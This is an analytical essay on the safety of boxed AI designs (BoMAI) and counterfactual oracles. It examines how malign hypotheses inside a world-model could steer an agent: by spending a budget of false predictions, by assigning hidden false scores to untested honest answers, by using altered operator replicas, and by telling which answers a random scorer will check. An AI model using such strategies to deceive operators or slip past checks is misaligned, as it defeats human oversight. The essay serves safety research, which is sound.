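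The reasoners might ignore a boxed agent. If they choose targets by importance, one computer in one room may rank low. Cohen asked what the odds were that our universe would be the easiest of all to take over. But another participant expected strongly diminishing returns from effort spent on any one universe. Once the reasoners have a good chance of success in one place, more effort there adds little, and lesser targets become attractive. In a naive model, this participant said, the reasoners would try to predict "essentially every universe".

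The computation required may limit this. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu notes that working out how the prior is used in other universes takes a great deal of computing power, which the reasoners could use for things they value directly. It takes even more if the target's behaviour depends on precise historical details. But he treats much of this work as something that needs doing only once, so a civilisation that has already done it for other targets could add one more with fairly little extra computation.

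The ideal BoMAI would be a significant target, because running its simulations of whole worlds would take far more computing power than our civilisation has. Dai expected the reasoners to look for worlds with more computing resources than their own, and a world that could run the ideal BoMAI would be a prime example. A practical version of BoMAI would lack this attraction.

A target that no ambitious civilisation wants could still interest other reasoners. Xu considers some who value accurate prediction for its own sake and might dominate the predictions behind unimportant decisions. He isn't sure whether they would be malign, though they might want to make our universe more predictable.

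### Usefulness and motive

People consult an adviser because its messages might change what they do. The reasoners need the same thing, so a measure that makes the agent's messages less influential usually makes the agent less useful as well. How closely the two are linked depends on what people do with the output:

| Use of the output | Value to people | Room for the reasoners to influence events |
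|---|---|---|
| A machine scores it and erases it | A test of the agent's ability | None in that episode |
| A machine checks it and people use what passes | A solution with the measured property | Any choice among solutions that pass |
| An expert reads free text and acts on it | Ideas that the expert would not have had | Anything that the expert finds convincing |

If nobody reads or uses the output, the reasoners have nothing to gain from a false prediction. They still have a reason to predict accurately, because this preserves their hypothesis's weight for a later episode with more at stake. We should therefore expect good results on harmless tests from both malign and honest hypotheses. If a person reads the output before erasing it, even a test has some effect outside the box, because the person leaves remembering it.

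For machine-checked output, Cohen gave the example of a system that reads the agent's text as a sequence of amino acids, makes the protein, measures some feature of it and returns a reward. This system has no operator to persuade, but its check constrains only the feature it measures. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, allows about $10^{130}$ sequences. If one in a trillion passes the test, about $10^{118}$ remain, or 392 bits of free choice. If people later use the protein as a medicine, the reasoners may care about a side effect that the machine didn't measure.

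The gap is much smaller when the check covers everything that users care about. For example, if people write down a mathematical statement and a reliable program verifies the agent's proof, they can use the theorem without trusting whoever found the proof. The reasoners can still choose between proofs, but this gives them little influence unless people also study the proofs for ideas.

The human operator is there for tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as constructing a good argument or proposing a research agenda. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn enough from data about cancer to propose groundbreaking research, even if its mentor is poor at studying cancer. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen said he would ask BoMAI how to make a safe AGI without a box, then ask in the next episode why that plan would fail.

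Reasoners would want to influence these decisions. Xu's example is the question of which program to write and run next. Beings in another universe might answer it with a program that shared their values, or even with themselves. Advice on building an unboxed AGI comes close to answering that question. If people followed it, the reasoners' influence would no longer depend on the room.

Christiano doubted that BoMAI would be so useful. He expected its answers to look good to a human without always being good, and thought that someone who relied on it would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. If he is right, the reasoners may gain less by manipulating a boxed agent than by manipulating its rivals. Cohen replied that the cancer researcher could test each proposal outside the box and return better able to judge the next one, until a correct idea was the one most likely to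 look plausible. This would make the agent more useful, but each success would also give people more reason to act on its next proposal.

Cohen had earlier considered rewarding the agent for making the operator better informed. After reading an answer, the operator would receive a randomly chosen prediction task and commit to a prediction before leaving. People would later score the prediction against what happened and reward the agent accordingly. He wasn't confident that this would work. If it did, the agent would have a reason to tell the truth about the subjects of the tasks, but the operator would also have good reason to trust answers shaped by a malign hypothesis.

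### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads it

The *counterfactual oracle*, the other design in the abstract, tries to keep the reader's reaction from affecting the reward. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts may find that some forecasts make themselves true. If it predicts that a company's share price will fall to zero, investors and customers may lose confidence, and the company may go bankrupt. The counterfactual oracle instead answers as if it expected nobody ever to read the answer.

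It works by occasionally withholding an answer. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device then decides whether to hide it from everyone. If the device hides it, an automatic system compares it with what really happens and gives the reward. If people read the answer, the oracle earns nothing. Let $E$ be the event that the device hides the answer, with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $R$ be the reward for accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the answer $a$, the oracle's expected reward is

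$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\cdot \mathbf{1}_E \mid a\right] = \varepsilon\ \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid a, E\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_E$ equals 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise. Only cases without a reader contribute, so the oracle gains nothing from a forecast that persuades people to make it true.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* asked whether the oracle could give the same answer to every question until someone read it and arranged for maximal reward. The reply was that the oracle cares only about the current episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. BoMAI's box relies on the same argument, which fails for simulated reasoners because they can benefit from what the reader does after the episode.

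Whether they gain or lose from this design depends on whether they can tell in advance which answers people will read. If they can't, every false answer risks meeting the automatic scorer, which would cost their hypothesis weight. But the risk is small when $\varepsilon$ is small. The expected number of false answers that reach a reader before the scorer catches one is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

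At $\varepsilon = 1\%$ this is 99, and at 50% it is 1. The design is therefore good at catching a hypothesis that repeatedly gives false answers. But when reasoners need only one false answer, a 1% chance of hiding the answer stops one attempt in a hundred. A higher $\varepsilon$ stops more attempts but also withholds more of the answers people wanted.

Reasoners who can tell whether the scorer or a person will see an answer can answer the scorer accurately and the person falsely. Their false answers then never count against them, no matter how many they give. With BoMAI, at least, the operator scores every message.

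The design's protection against them therefore depends on the random device. One participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* quotes an earlier argument by Christiano that random checks of this kind guarantee good behaviour in the unchecked cases, provided the randomisation is "unpredictable to the learner". A physical source of noise, consulted after the oracle has answered, could meet this condition. A software generator might not, because a world-model that simulates the computer in detail could predict its next number. The question could also help the reasoners guess whether an answer will be scored. If people hide 1% of routine answers but only 0.01% of answers in an emergency, a false answer in an emergency is a hundred times less likely to be scored.

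The counterfactual oracle is also less useful than an ordinary adviser. Armstrong's *Contest*, which offered prizes for good questions to ask such oracles, warns that users can't ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. The answer describes a world in which nobody read it, which may differ from one in which someone did. These limits reduce what reasoners can do with an answer, but readers can still act on it.

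Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a plain sequence predictor could replace the reward-seeking oracle and keep the counterfactual feature. Such a predictor pursues no reward, so it has no motive to manipulate anyone. Simulated reasoners in its leading hypothesis could still have a motive, and they would face the same gamble over which answers people read.

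## How could a malign hypothesis steer the agent and stay credible?

Simulated reasoners can steer BoMAI with a false prediction about either the message it sends or the messages it doesn't send. The operator's score tests only the first kind of prediction, so the reasoners lose very different amounts of posterior weight depending on which kind they use.

### False predictions that the operator tests

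Suppose that a malign hypothesis is 50 bits shorter than the intended one and that both have predicted equally well so far. The malign one then has $2^{50}$ times the weight. A false prediction shrinks this ratio by the factor by which the intended model gave more probability to what actually happened. If $n$ false predictions cost $c$ bits each,

$$\log_2 \frac{w(\text{malign}\mid h)}{w(\text{intended}\mid h)} = 50 - c\,n$$

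A malign hypothesis loses 10 bits to the intended model on a false prediction if the intended model gave the actual event about a thousand times as much probability, for instance 99.9% against 0.1%. After five such predictions, a malign hypothesis that started 50 bits ahead is at even odds with the intended model.

| False predictions so far | Remaining lead | Odds in favour of the malign hypothesis |
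|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 bits | a quadrillion to 1 |
| 1 | 40 bits | a trillion to 1 |
| 4 | 10 bits | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 bits | 1 to 1 |
| 6 | −10 bits | 1 to about 1,000 |

The fifth false prediction steers the agent as well as the first did, because the malign hypothesis still leads by 10 bits when the agent acts on it. A MAP agent follows the leading hypothesis however small its lead. An agent that used the Bayes mixture would barely be affected by the smaller lead, since a 10-bit lead gives the malign hypothesis 99.9% of the two hypotheses' combined weight.

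The reasoners need a false prediction of this kind when the message they want the agent to send would earn a poor score. For example, the message might be so alarming that the operator runs for the door. The agent would then lose the rest of the episode's rewards, so with an accurate model it would never send that message. The reasoners can instead falsely predict that the operator will stay and keep giving high scores. The agent sends the message and the operator leaves. The hypothesis loses weight, but by then the operator is outside and acting on the message.

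Smaller distortions are much cheaper. Say that an episode consists of one message, which earns either full marks or nothing. The honest message has an 80% chance of full marks, and the message the reasoners prefer has a 70% chance. They only have to predict 81% for their own message to make the agent choose it. The average cost per episode is

$$0.7\,\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.81} + 0.3\,\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.19} \approx 0.05 \text{ bits}$$

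The hypothesis gains a little weight whenever the message gets full marks and loses somewhat more when it doesn't. The average net loss is about 0.05 bits per episode, so a lead of 50 bits lasts for about a thousand episodes. A lead that size allows either five flagrant falsehoods or about a thousand slight ones.

### A limit on the errors, but not on their dates

Solomonoff's bound puts a ceiling on the total. Let $M$ be the mixture's probability that the next bit is a 1, let $\mu$ be the true probability, and let $K(\mu)$ be the description length of the true source. Then

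$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The bound follows because the mixture includes the true hypothesis, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The mixture therefore gives any data at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them, so its total log loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits higher. A squared error of size $s$ adds at least $2s/\ln 2$ bits, or about $2.9s$, to this excess on average, so dividing $K(\mu)$ by $2/\ln 2$ gives the bound on the total expected squared error.

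For a source of 400 bits, the ceiling on total squared error is about 139. If the malign and intended hypotheses are the only serious contenders, the 50-bit difference between them replaces the 400 bits, and the ceiling drops to about 17. Both of the strategies above stay below that. Five flagrant falsehoods have squared errors of nearly 1 each, for a total of about 5, and a thousand slight ones have squared errors of $0.11^2$ each, for a total of about 12.

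The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. If the malign hypothesis predicts correctly for a million episodes, the two hypotheses keep their relative weights, and the full 50 bits are still available in episode 1,000,001. The long run of good predictions isn't evidence against the malign hypothesis, because its reasoners would have predicted correctly during that run anyway. It is evidence against ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong theory of how operators judge chemistry, which would cause errors whenever someone asked about chemistry.

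### How many bad episodes does the theorem allow?

Christiano made this point in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, writing that the safety theorem is "consistent with the aliens causing trouble any finite number of times". As with memory tampering, the safety argument assumes that people get through those episodes without a disaster.

Dai asked whether one could calculate how long the agent would take to become benign, and whether that time was impractically large. He added that the answer might be of only academic interest if a single malign episode could be disastrous, and suggested that people need either a guarantee for every episode or a bound on the total harm. He also objected to a sentence in the draft that took the theorem as a sign that everything works to keep the agent benign throughout its life, because this would be misleading if alien superintelligences could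 control the agent before it became benign.

Cohen agreed that it would then be misleading, and that the draft hadn't mentioned the assumption of surviving until the limit. But he didn't expect aliens to control the agent, because the draft's prior penalised slow programs, though he gave no bound. When he later revised the post, he wrote that he suspected the agent was unambitious for its entire life, and that he had put "asymptotically" in the title because he had formally shown only the asymptotic result.

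I doubt that anyone could supply the date Dai asked for without excluding malign hypotheses by some other means. For any episode, say number $10^{12}$, the prior includes hypotheses whose inhabitants predict honestly until then and falsely afterwards, and the delay doesn't make their programs longer. A bound on the total harm is easier to write down but may be worthless. If the budget allows five harmful episodes and each can do harm of at most $H$, the total is at most $5H$. When $H$ includes the loss of human control over the future, a single episode could cause that loss, so limiting the number to five gives little protection.

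Cohen did consider a way to keep people safe while they waited. The designers could let the human mentor choose every action for the first $E$ episodes. The episode after which the theorem guarantees a benign model is the later of two dates:

$$i_0 = \max\{i',\ i''\}$$

By time $i'$, the top model is no longer one of those that the prior's penalty was meant to eliminate. By time $i''$, the top model accurately predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour. Cohen first hoped to choose $E$ large enough to cover both times. This works in principle for $i'$, though nobody knows when $i'$ falls, but raising $E$ also raises $i''$, because the agent acts as the mentor does during the mentor's period and its own plans go untested until the mentor steps aside.

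Cohen concluded that with a large enough $E$, the agent would be benign in the first episode it controlled, might then not be benign for a while, and would eventually become benign permanently. During the uncertain period, a model could be dangerous only if it was inaccurate. He compared this to a self-driving car, which has to be confused to be dangerous.

The comparison does not carry over to simulated reasoners. A confused car makes errors wherever its model of the road is poor, mostly in places where an error does not do the most harm. Simulated reasoners may know exactly what the operator would do and predict something else when an error would do the most harm. They can also keep their lead through the mentor's period by predicting all $E$ episodes correctly, which loses them nothing relative to the intended hypothesis, and they can learn a good deal about the operator if their universe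 depends on the agent's actions.

Christiano was also happy to study an algorithm's safety in the limit as a guide to what happens in finite time, but he thought its usefulness should then be studied in the limit too. If an algorithm became safe only because it had become too slow to compete with its rivals, its safety at that point would reveal little about the period in which anyone might run it. Cohen agreed with the principle but didn't think BoMAI became safe in this way.

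### False predictions that nobody tests

Every tested falsehood draws on a finite budget. A participant in the same discussion described a world-model that could steer the agent without spending any of it. The model works out the true score of every message the agent might send, and then

- reports the true scores of all messages that the mentor might choose;
- picks a favourite among the messages that would score at least as well as the mentor's best one, and reports its true score;
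- reports whatever it likes for every other message, as long as it stays below the favourite's score.

In the simplest version it reports zero for all the rest. The agent compares the reported scores and sends the favourite. These are invented numbers for one episode:

| Message | True score | Score the model predicts | Does anyone test the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.95 | 0 | No |
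| Manipulative answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes, and it is correct |
| Mentor's best answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | When the mentor takes over, and it is correct |

The agent sends the manipulative answer, the operator gives it 0.90, and the model has correctly predicted everything that happened. The model therefore loses no weight relative to the intended model and can do the same in every later episode. It doesn't need a lead of 50 bits, since a lead of one bit would last just as long. Solomonoff's bound doesn't prevent this, because it counts only errors about what the agent observes.

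The model also satisfies Cohen and colleagues' learning theorems, because it is accurate about the agent's own plan and the mentor's behaviour, and 0.90 is more than 0.60. The participant thought it "not implausible" that such a model would remain the MAP model forever. Cohen answered that any such model is either excluded by an assumption of the safety theorem or benign in the theorem's sense.

Christiano had noted the same weakness in a parenthetical remark while arguing that a bad model must eventually stop causing trouble. The bad model might agree with the intended model about everything the agent does and still do harm by predicting lower rewards for what the agent doesn't do. His remedy was to have the agent explore. If the two models also agree about the exploratory episodes, the bad one can't discourage exploration, and if they disagree, the data will eventually show that the bad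 one is wrong.

BoMAI's exploration can only expose errors about things the mentor would do. The malign and intended models make the same predictions for a mentor's episode, so their disagreement about the honest answer adds nothing to the expected information gain and gives the agent no reason to call the mentor. BoMAI's exploration does not involve asking a human about the answers on which leading hypotheses disagree.

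### What the reasoners can't get for free

This method gives the reasoners less freedom than a tested falsehood does. The operator must actually give the message its score, so the reasoners can't use the message to frighten the operator out of the room in the first step. They also can't use a research proposal that a careful expert would mark down. They can only use messages that the operator likes, so the honest operator's judgement limits them somewhat, though only on the qualities the operator can perceive.

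The reasoners can steer the agent with accurate predictions only if their manipulative message scores higher than the mentor's best answer. If the mentor's best answer scored 0.92 and the manipulative message 0.90, the reasoners would need a false prediction that someone might test. They could overstate the score of their own message, which the operator would check in every episode. Or they could understate the mentor's score, which the data would reveal only when the mentor took over. A designer can therefore leave the reasoners fewer messages to choose from by hiring a better mentor. But people want BoMAI for answers that no mentor could give, and the more it surpasses the mentor, the more messages score above the mentor's best answer.

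Understating the mentor's score is risky for a malign model with a narrow lead but becomes nearly safe as the lead grows. Set the exploration constant $\eta$ to 0.5, and suppose that one episode with the mentor would settle which of two models is right. If the malign model leads by one bit, the weights are two thirds and one third, the expected gain is 0.64, and the agent calls the mentor with a probability of 32%. If it leads by 50 bits, the expected gain is about $3\times10^{-14}$, and the agent would call the mentor over this disagreement alone about once in 60 trillion episodes. The probability falls because the agent calculates its expected gain from the same weights that the malign hypothesis dominates. Other uncertainties may lead the agent to call the mentor sooner, though less and less often.

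The third limit is that the honest answer must stay untried. A person chooses the mentor's messages, so a model can't reliably predict which ones will never be sent. A model that predicts a score of zero with certainty is ruled out if the mentor sends the honest answer and the operator gives it a high score. The reasoners can reduce this risk by keeping the falsehood small. They don't have to predict 0 for the honest answer when 0.89 is enough to rank it below 0.90. If scores are again the chance of full marks, a model that predicts 89% where the truth is 95% loses about 0.03 bits on average each time the prediction is tested. As the participant pointed out, predicting zero does save computation, because the model doesn't have to simulate what the operator would say about the message.

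### Does it help to plan with one model?

The choice between a MAP model and a mixture matters for both methods, and Cohen saw BoMAI's use of MAP as a defence. This came up after Christiano found that the penalty on slow programs in the draft's prior would have no effect for an enormously long time. Cohen then estimated a chance of about one in five that malign hypotheses would dominate that prior at some finite time. He considered this very high and conceded the point. When Christiano asked why his estimate wasn't higher, Cohen answered in part that Christiano's argument concerned a mixture, in which many malign hypotheses can combine their influence.

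Cohen was willing to bet that a group of malign hypotheses with a tenth of the posterior weight between them, or even a fiftieth, could take over the world through a mixture. MAP uses only the hypothesis with the most posterior weight, so hypotheses can't combine their influence. As Cohen put it, "if you're not first, you're last".

The example with the honest answer shows how a small share might suffice. Let malign hypotheses hold a share $s$ of the weight and predict 0 for the honest answer, while all the other hypotheses predict the true scores. A mixture agent values the honest answer at $(1-s)\times 0.95$ and the manipulative one at 0.90, so it picks the manipulative one if

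$$s > 1-\frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 5.3\%$$

If the malign hypotheses had a fiftieth of the weight, they could lower the honest answer's value only to 0.931. To steer the agent, they would need a message that truly scores more than that, and they would have to assign low values to every better one. There may be a great many such messages among all the texts that fit on a screen. A MAP agent would ignore the malign hypotheses as long as an honest hypothesis had the most weight. If sixty malign hypotheses had 1% of the weight each and the intended one had 40%, the mixture would be mostly malign, but the MAP model would be the intended one.

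Christiano didn't see how MAP helped. He expected the simplest model to contain reasoners for most possible laws of physics, so it would not need a team. Cohen hadn't realised that Christiano thought a single malign hypothesis might well have the largest share. Christiano also suggested that picking the top model is roughly equivalent to drawing one at random from the prior, because whichever model happens to be slightly more compressible comes first. Many programs have almost the same length, so arbitrary details of the programming language decide their order.

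If he is right, malign hypotheses with a total share of 2% have about a 2% chance of supplying the top model, but that model then has complete control. Under a mixture, the same share is certain to give them a slight influence. MAP can even give control to a small minority. Suppose one malign hypothesis has 2% of the weight and a thousand slightly different honest ones have 0.098% each. The MAP agent then plans with the malign model, even though honest hypotheses hold 98% of the weight. Whether MAP protects the agent thus depends on which side has its weight divided among more programs, and nobody knows which side that is.

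MAP has a second disadvantage when reasoners make false predictions that get tested. If every hypothesis makes definite predictions, one error eliminates it. Let the true hypothesis have a description length of $K$ bits. A mixture predictor follows the majority of the weight, so each of its errors eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis always survives, so the mixture makes at most $K$ errors. A MAP predictor follows only the top hypothesis, so an error may eliminate only that one. Malign hypotheses can't combine their weight under MAP, but they can mislead the predictor one after another. Every hypothesis that can rank ahead of the true one has a prior weight of at least $2^{-K}$, so there are at most $2^K$ of them. For $K=20$, the worst case is 20 errors with a mixture and about a million with MAP.

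Malign hypotheses may still be able to combine their prior weight inside a single model. A world-model in BoMAI's list can read random bits, and one possible model runs those bits as a program and prints the output. Its predictions are a mixture over all programs, although the agent counts it as one hypothesis. Cohen mentioned this in the 2019 discussion, when explaining why the draft didn't simply favour machines with few internal states. He said universal machines would dominate such a prior, which would defeat the purpose of using MAP.

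If a million malign hypotheses each have a thirty-second of the intended model's weight, none of them can be the MAP model alone. Together they have about 32,000 times the intended model's weight, and if it takes 10 bits to specify a machine that contains them all, that machine still has about 32 times the intended model's weight. It becomes the MAP model, and nearly all of its predictions come from malign programs. The prior in the journal version of the BoMAI paper again gives more weight to machines with fewer states, so Cohen's concern may apply to it as well. But during an episode such a machine would have to run its programs in the limited memory, where every cell carries a penalty that lowers the machine's weight.

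## Do the theorem's definition and assumption exclude malign hypotheses?

A malign hypothesis whose only false predictions are about messages nobody sends never loses weight to the true model $\mu$. The data can't remove it, so the prior's penalty on memory would have to remove it. The safety theorem relies on that penalty to remove every accurate model that is non-benign. We therefore need to check whether such a hypothesis counts as non-benign and whether it needs more memory than $\mu$.

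### Cohen's either-or reply

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen replied to the participant who had described the steering model. He said the description covers a set of models, one for each way of picking the favourite message. A model that picks its favourite for its effects outside the room predicts rewards that depend on outside events, which the agent's message affects. That makes the model non-benign, and the safety assumption excludes it. A model that picks its favourite in any other way is benign.

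The participant doubted this at first. The steering model's false scores are all zeros, and a zero doesn't depend on anything outside the room, so the model seemed to meet the definition. The participant also suspected that Cohen was asking whether a world-model could give the agent bad incentives, while the participant was imagining a world-model with malicious goals of its own. In a later edit, the participant accepted that the assumption covers the non-benign versions, and the exchange ended there.

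They were discussing a draft whose prior penalised computing time. It assumed that a model wastes computation if it simulates outside events during the episode. In the version published in 2020, Cohen and his co-authors replaced this with the Space Requirements Assumption, which is about memory. Cohen's either-or still makes sense, because it concerns what the predicted rewards depend on. But his claim that the assumption excludes models that simulate outside events now needs an argument about memory.

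The change also revives the participant's objection that the steering model saves work by predicting zero for messages it doesn't favour. Cohen had replied, "Only the on-policy computation is accounted for", so time saved on messages the agent never sends didn't matter. In the published version, each model has a single memory limit for all messages. The true model has to be right about every message, so its limit must cover the one that needs the most memory. A rival model that is right about fewer messages might need less.

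### Reasoners who look outside during the episode

Cohen's reply works best for reasoners who plan while the door is locked. Suppose an episode consists of one message. The machine reads the message, simulates the operator's reaction, then simulates what the operator does after leaving. If the outcome suits the reasoners, the machine outputs the true score. Otherwise it outputs zero.

On Cohen's view this model is non-benign, and it is the kind the assumption is meant to exclude. It should need extra memory, because the machine has to store the state of the room while it models the outside world. If a rough sketch of the outside world takes 200 extra cells and $\beta$ is 1/10, the model's prior weight falls by a factor of $10^{200}$.

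The machine may not need the extra cells, though, because it can erase a cell and use it again. Suppose predicting the operator's reaction takes 500 cells of scratch space at the busiest moment. Once the machine has worked out the score, those cells are free, and a 200-cell sketch of the outside fits into them. The limit $\ell$ only has to cover the largest number of cells in use at once, so the sketch doesn't increase it.

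Participants in the 2019 discussion had a similar worry about computing time. One suggested that simulating the operator's life after the episode might help to predict what he does in the room. Cohen replied that such a simulation could be partly useful without harming the argument, as long as a shorter computation could do the same job. He wanted to derive this from the more basic principle that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating an incompatible one, but he couldn't find a way to formalise it. The participant doubted that the principle holds in general, because in a fractal world every detail of one course of events might turn up inside another.

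With a penalty on memory, the outside simulation doesn't even have to be useful, as long as it fits into cells that the true model also needs at another time.

### Reasoners who plan between episodes

The reasoners can do all their planning between episodes, when the machine can use its unlimited tape. Designers can't remove that tape because the true model needs it too. A civilisation on the tape could go through every possible message, forecast its effects, and choose the one it prefers before the door locks. Cohen and colleagues don't discuss models of this kind.

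The reasoners must then carry their choice into the episode. The machine can't move along the unlimited tape while the door is locked, so it has to keep the favourite message in its limited cells. A 1,000-character message takes up 6,000 cells. With $\beta=1/10$, storing it would divide the model's prior weight by $10^{6000}$.

Lemma 1 is the strongest argument against such a plan. A small enough $\beta$ almost certainly excludes every model that uses more memory than $\mu$, benign or not. This also counts against most alien civilisations, because a machine whose built-in rules are the physics of another universe would have to load a description of our physics into the limited cells before it could simulate the room. A 150-bit description would occupy at least 150 cells. The true model has our physics in its built-in rules, and the journal version adds only about 10 cells to the memory count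 for a machine with a thousand internal states.

The reasoners can avoid both penalties if their universe has the same laws as ours and they store their choice in the operator. Dai's argument about replicas already involves simulators who build physical copies of a predictor's surroundings. The reasoners would likewise build a copy of the sealed room, with a copy of the operator inside. They would alter the copy's brain so that he dislikes the honest answer but reacts exactly as the real operator does to the messages that people will test.

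During the episode, the machine simulates this room with the ordinary laws of physics. The altered brain has as many atoms as the original, so the simulation can use the same $\ell$ cells as $\mu$. If the replica's starting conditions take no more internal states to specify, the total memory is no larger either. The predictions for the three messages in the earlier example might be:

| Message | Real operator's score | Altered operator's score |
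|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Manipulative answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mentor's best answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The agent sends the manipulative answer and receives 0.90, as predicted. To steer it reliably, the reasoners must make their operator dislike every message that would really score above 0.90.

An altered operator also works better than a stored message when an episode involves conversation. If an episode has ten messages and the operator could give any of 1,000 replies between each message and the next, a complete plan has to cover $10^{27}$ sequences of replies. No short list could cover them all, but an altered operator reacts to whatever the agent displays.

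Changing one reaction in a brain without disturbing others may be extremely difficult. But the reasoners have unlimited time to work on it, and an unwanted change matters only if someone sends a message that reveals it.

### Is the altered operator benign?

A world-model is benign if its rewards match some real-world feature that doesn't depend on the effects that actions in the same episode have outside the room. For the altered-operator model, that feature can be the score the real operator types, except that it counts as 0.05 whenever the screen shows the honest answer. The screen and the typed score are both in the room, so the model is benign by this definition, even though the reasoners chose the exception for its effects outside the room.

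The definition is about causes, and outside events don't cause the exception. Cohen might object that the reasoners chose it with those events in mind, but they relied on a forecast that they made before the episode began, and an event can't cause an earlier forecast of itself.

The definition also doesn't depend on how a program computes its rewards. A model that looks outside during the episode could predict the same rewards as a model with an altered operator. In that case, either both are benign or neither is. If both are benign, the theorem allows both. If neither is, the model with the altered operator is non-benign and needs no more memory than $\mu$, which contradicts the Space Requirements Assumption.

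Which of these is right depends on what counts as a feature. Cohen and colleagues formally allow any function from the state of the world to a number between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this seems to make every world-model benign. The computer in the room keeps a record of the agent's messages. For any model, we can define a feature that computes from this record the probability the model gives to each reward, then uses random air motion in the room to sample a reward with those probabilities. This feature depends only on things in the room. Even $\nu^\dagger$, which the definition was designed to exclude, would therefore be benign.

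Cohen and colleagues must intend something stricter, because they allow for non-benign models that match nothing recognisable, and no such model could exist if contrived features counted as recognisable. But they don't specify which features count.

A stricter standard might still fail to exclude a malign model that bases its rewards on the operator's intentions. While reading a research proposal, the operator may decide to carry it out, and that decision is a recognisable fact about a person in the room, just as the typed score is. The model could predict the true score for proposals that the operator decides to carry out and zero for the rest, apart from anything the mentor might send. Its rewards would then be good evidence of what happens outside the room, although outside events would not cause them. The model would need little extra memory, because an accurate simulation of the operator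 already contains the decision.

In the 2019 discussion, Cohen awarded David Krueger a prize for the related point that a model could reuse its simulation of human thoughts when it simulates future events. Cohen accepted that some reuse was possible, but he didn't expect the operator to think of everything outside the room that matters for predicting later episodes. This is a good reply for a model that has to predict the outside world accurately from the operator's thoughts, but reasoners who want a particular proposal carried out need only a fair indication that it will be.

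### Models that are no larger than the truth

A malign model might also be crude and use less memory than $\mu$. Whether the theorem deals with it depends on where its predictions are wrong.

The assumption doesn't have to exclude a malign hypothesis that is wrong about things that happen. To be $\varepsilon$-accurate, a model must be nearly right about the entire future taken together. A model that always predicts an 81% chance of full marks when the truth is 80% fails this test, because enough episodes would distinguish the two with near certainty. Cohen and colleagues chose this strict measure so that their assumption would apply to fewer models. Hutter's convergence theorem eventually removes the models that aren't $\varepsilon$-accurate.

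The memory penalty can delay their removal, however. Suppose a crude model saves 10 cells and $\beta$ is $10^{-33}$, the earlier rough estimate. The saving gives it a lead of 330 orders of magnitude, or about 1,100 bits. If it loses 0.05 bits per episode to the true model, it stays ahead for about 22,000 episodes. A smaller $\beta$ would lengthen this period.

Convergence doesn't remove a model that is wrong only about messages nobody sends. We can construct a simple example without simulated reasoners. In BoMAI's list of models, each whole message is a single symbol on the action tape, and a machine's rules specify what it does when it reads each symbol. Suppose we replace the true model's rules for the honest answer with its rules for a line of gibberish. The new machine has the same number of states and cells, but it treats the honest answer as gibberish and predicts everything else correctly.

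In the journal version, the prior depends only on the number of states and cells, so this altered machine has the same prior weight as $\mu$. The two remain tied until someone sends the honest answer. BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily, so it might plan with either.

If contrived features don't count, the altered machine is non-benign, because no recognisable feature of the room gives the honest answer the same score as a line of gibberish. The assumption requires every accurate non-benign model to use more memory than $\mu$, so it is false if there is even one message that the agent and the mentor will almost certainly never send and whose true score differs from another message's. A screen with room for 1,000 characters can show about $10^{1806}$ different messages, so there should be many that meet these conditions.

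One could call this a technicality and reword the assumption to cover only models that give the agent a reason to affect the outside world, but the reworded assumption wouldn't exclude the altered operator. Neither he nor the altered machine gives the agent such a reason, so the rewording only stops the machine from being a counterexample. It does seem close to what Cohen and his co-authors wanted, and it keeps the link between memory and simulating the outside.

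Some models might use even less memory than $\mu$. Suppose the most demanding messages ask the operator to memorise a 20-digit number and repeat it later. Storing the number takes about 67 cells. If every other message leaves those cells unused, a model that predicts zero for all memory tests doesn't need them. With $\beta=1/10$, its shorter tape multiplies its prior weight by $10^{67}$. As long as nobody gives the operator a memory test, the penalty favours this less accurate model, and the reasoners could use a few of the saved cells to store a choice of their own.

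This saving might not exist. If the true model has to simulate the room atom by atom, the cells that describe the operator's brain already encode whatever he has memorised, so a memory test needs no extra cells. The model that would have used less space then has no advantage, but the altered operator still fits in the same space.

### What the control tasks can show

The evidence for the assumption is the comparison of neural networks in OpenAI Gym. Cohen and colleagues took the leaderboard from 3 September 2019, left out tasks in which the agent sees only raw pixels, and found suitable networks for ten tasks. Several other tasks had no neural network among the agents that scored above the median.

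| Task | State variables | Width of the smallest suitable network |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, continuous controls | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 24 |
| Two-link swinging arm | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | 8 | 128 |
| Two-legged walker | 11 | 64 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal robot | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal robot, hard course | 24 | 1,600 |

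The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.9. But even a perfect relationship between size and memory wouldn't exclude the altered operator, because the altered room is as large as the real one. The same is true of the machine that treats the honest answer as gibberish. These models differ from $\mu$ in what they predict about untested messages, and the comparison includes no such difference.

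The networks also differ from a world-model because they choose actions that earn a good score, which they can do without predicting what would happen after every other action. If anything, this suggests that good behaviour on the tested path may take less memory than a complete model of the environment.

The assumption also covers every accurate non-benign program, including any that reasoners have designed to save memory. A trend across ten networks can't rule out exceptions, and an agent that always picks the program with the most weight will pick an exception if the prior favours it.

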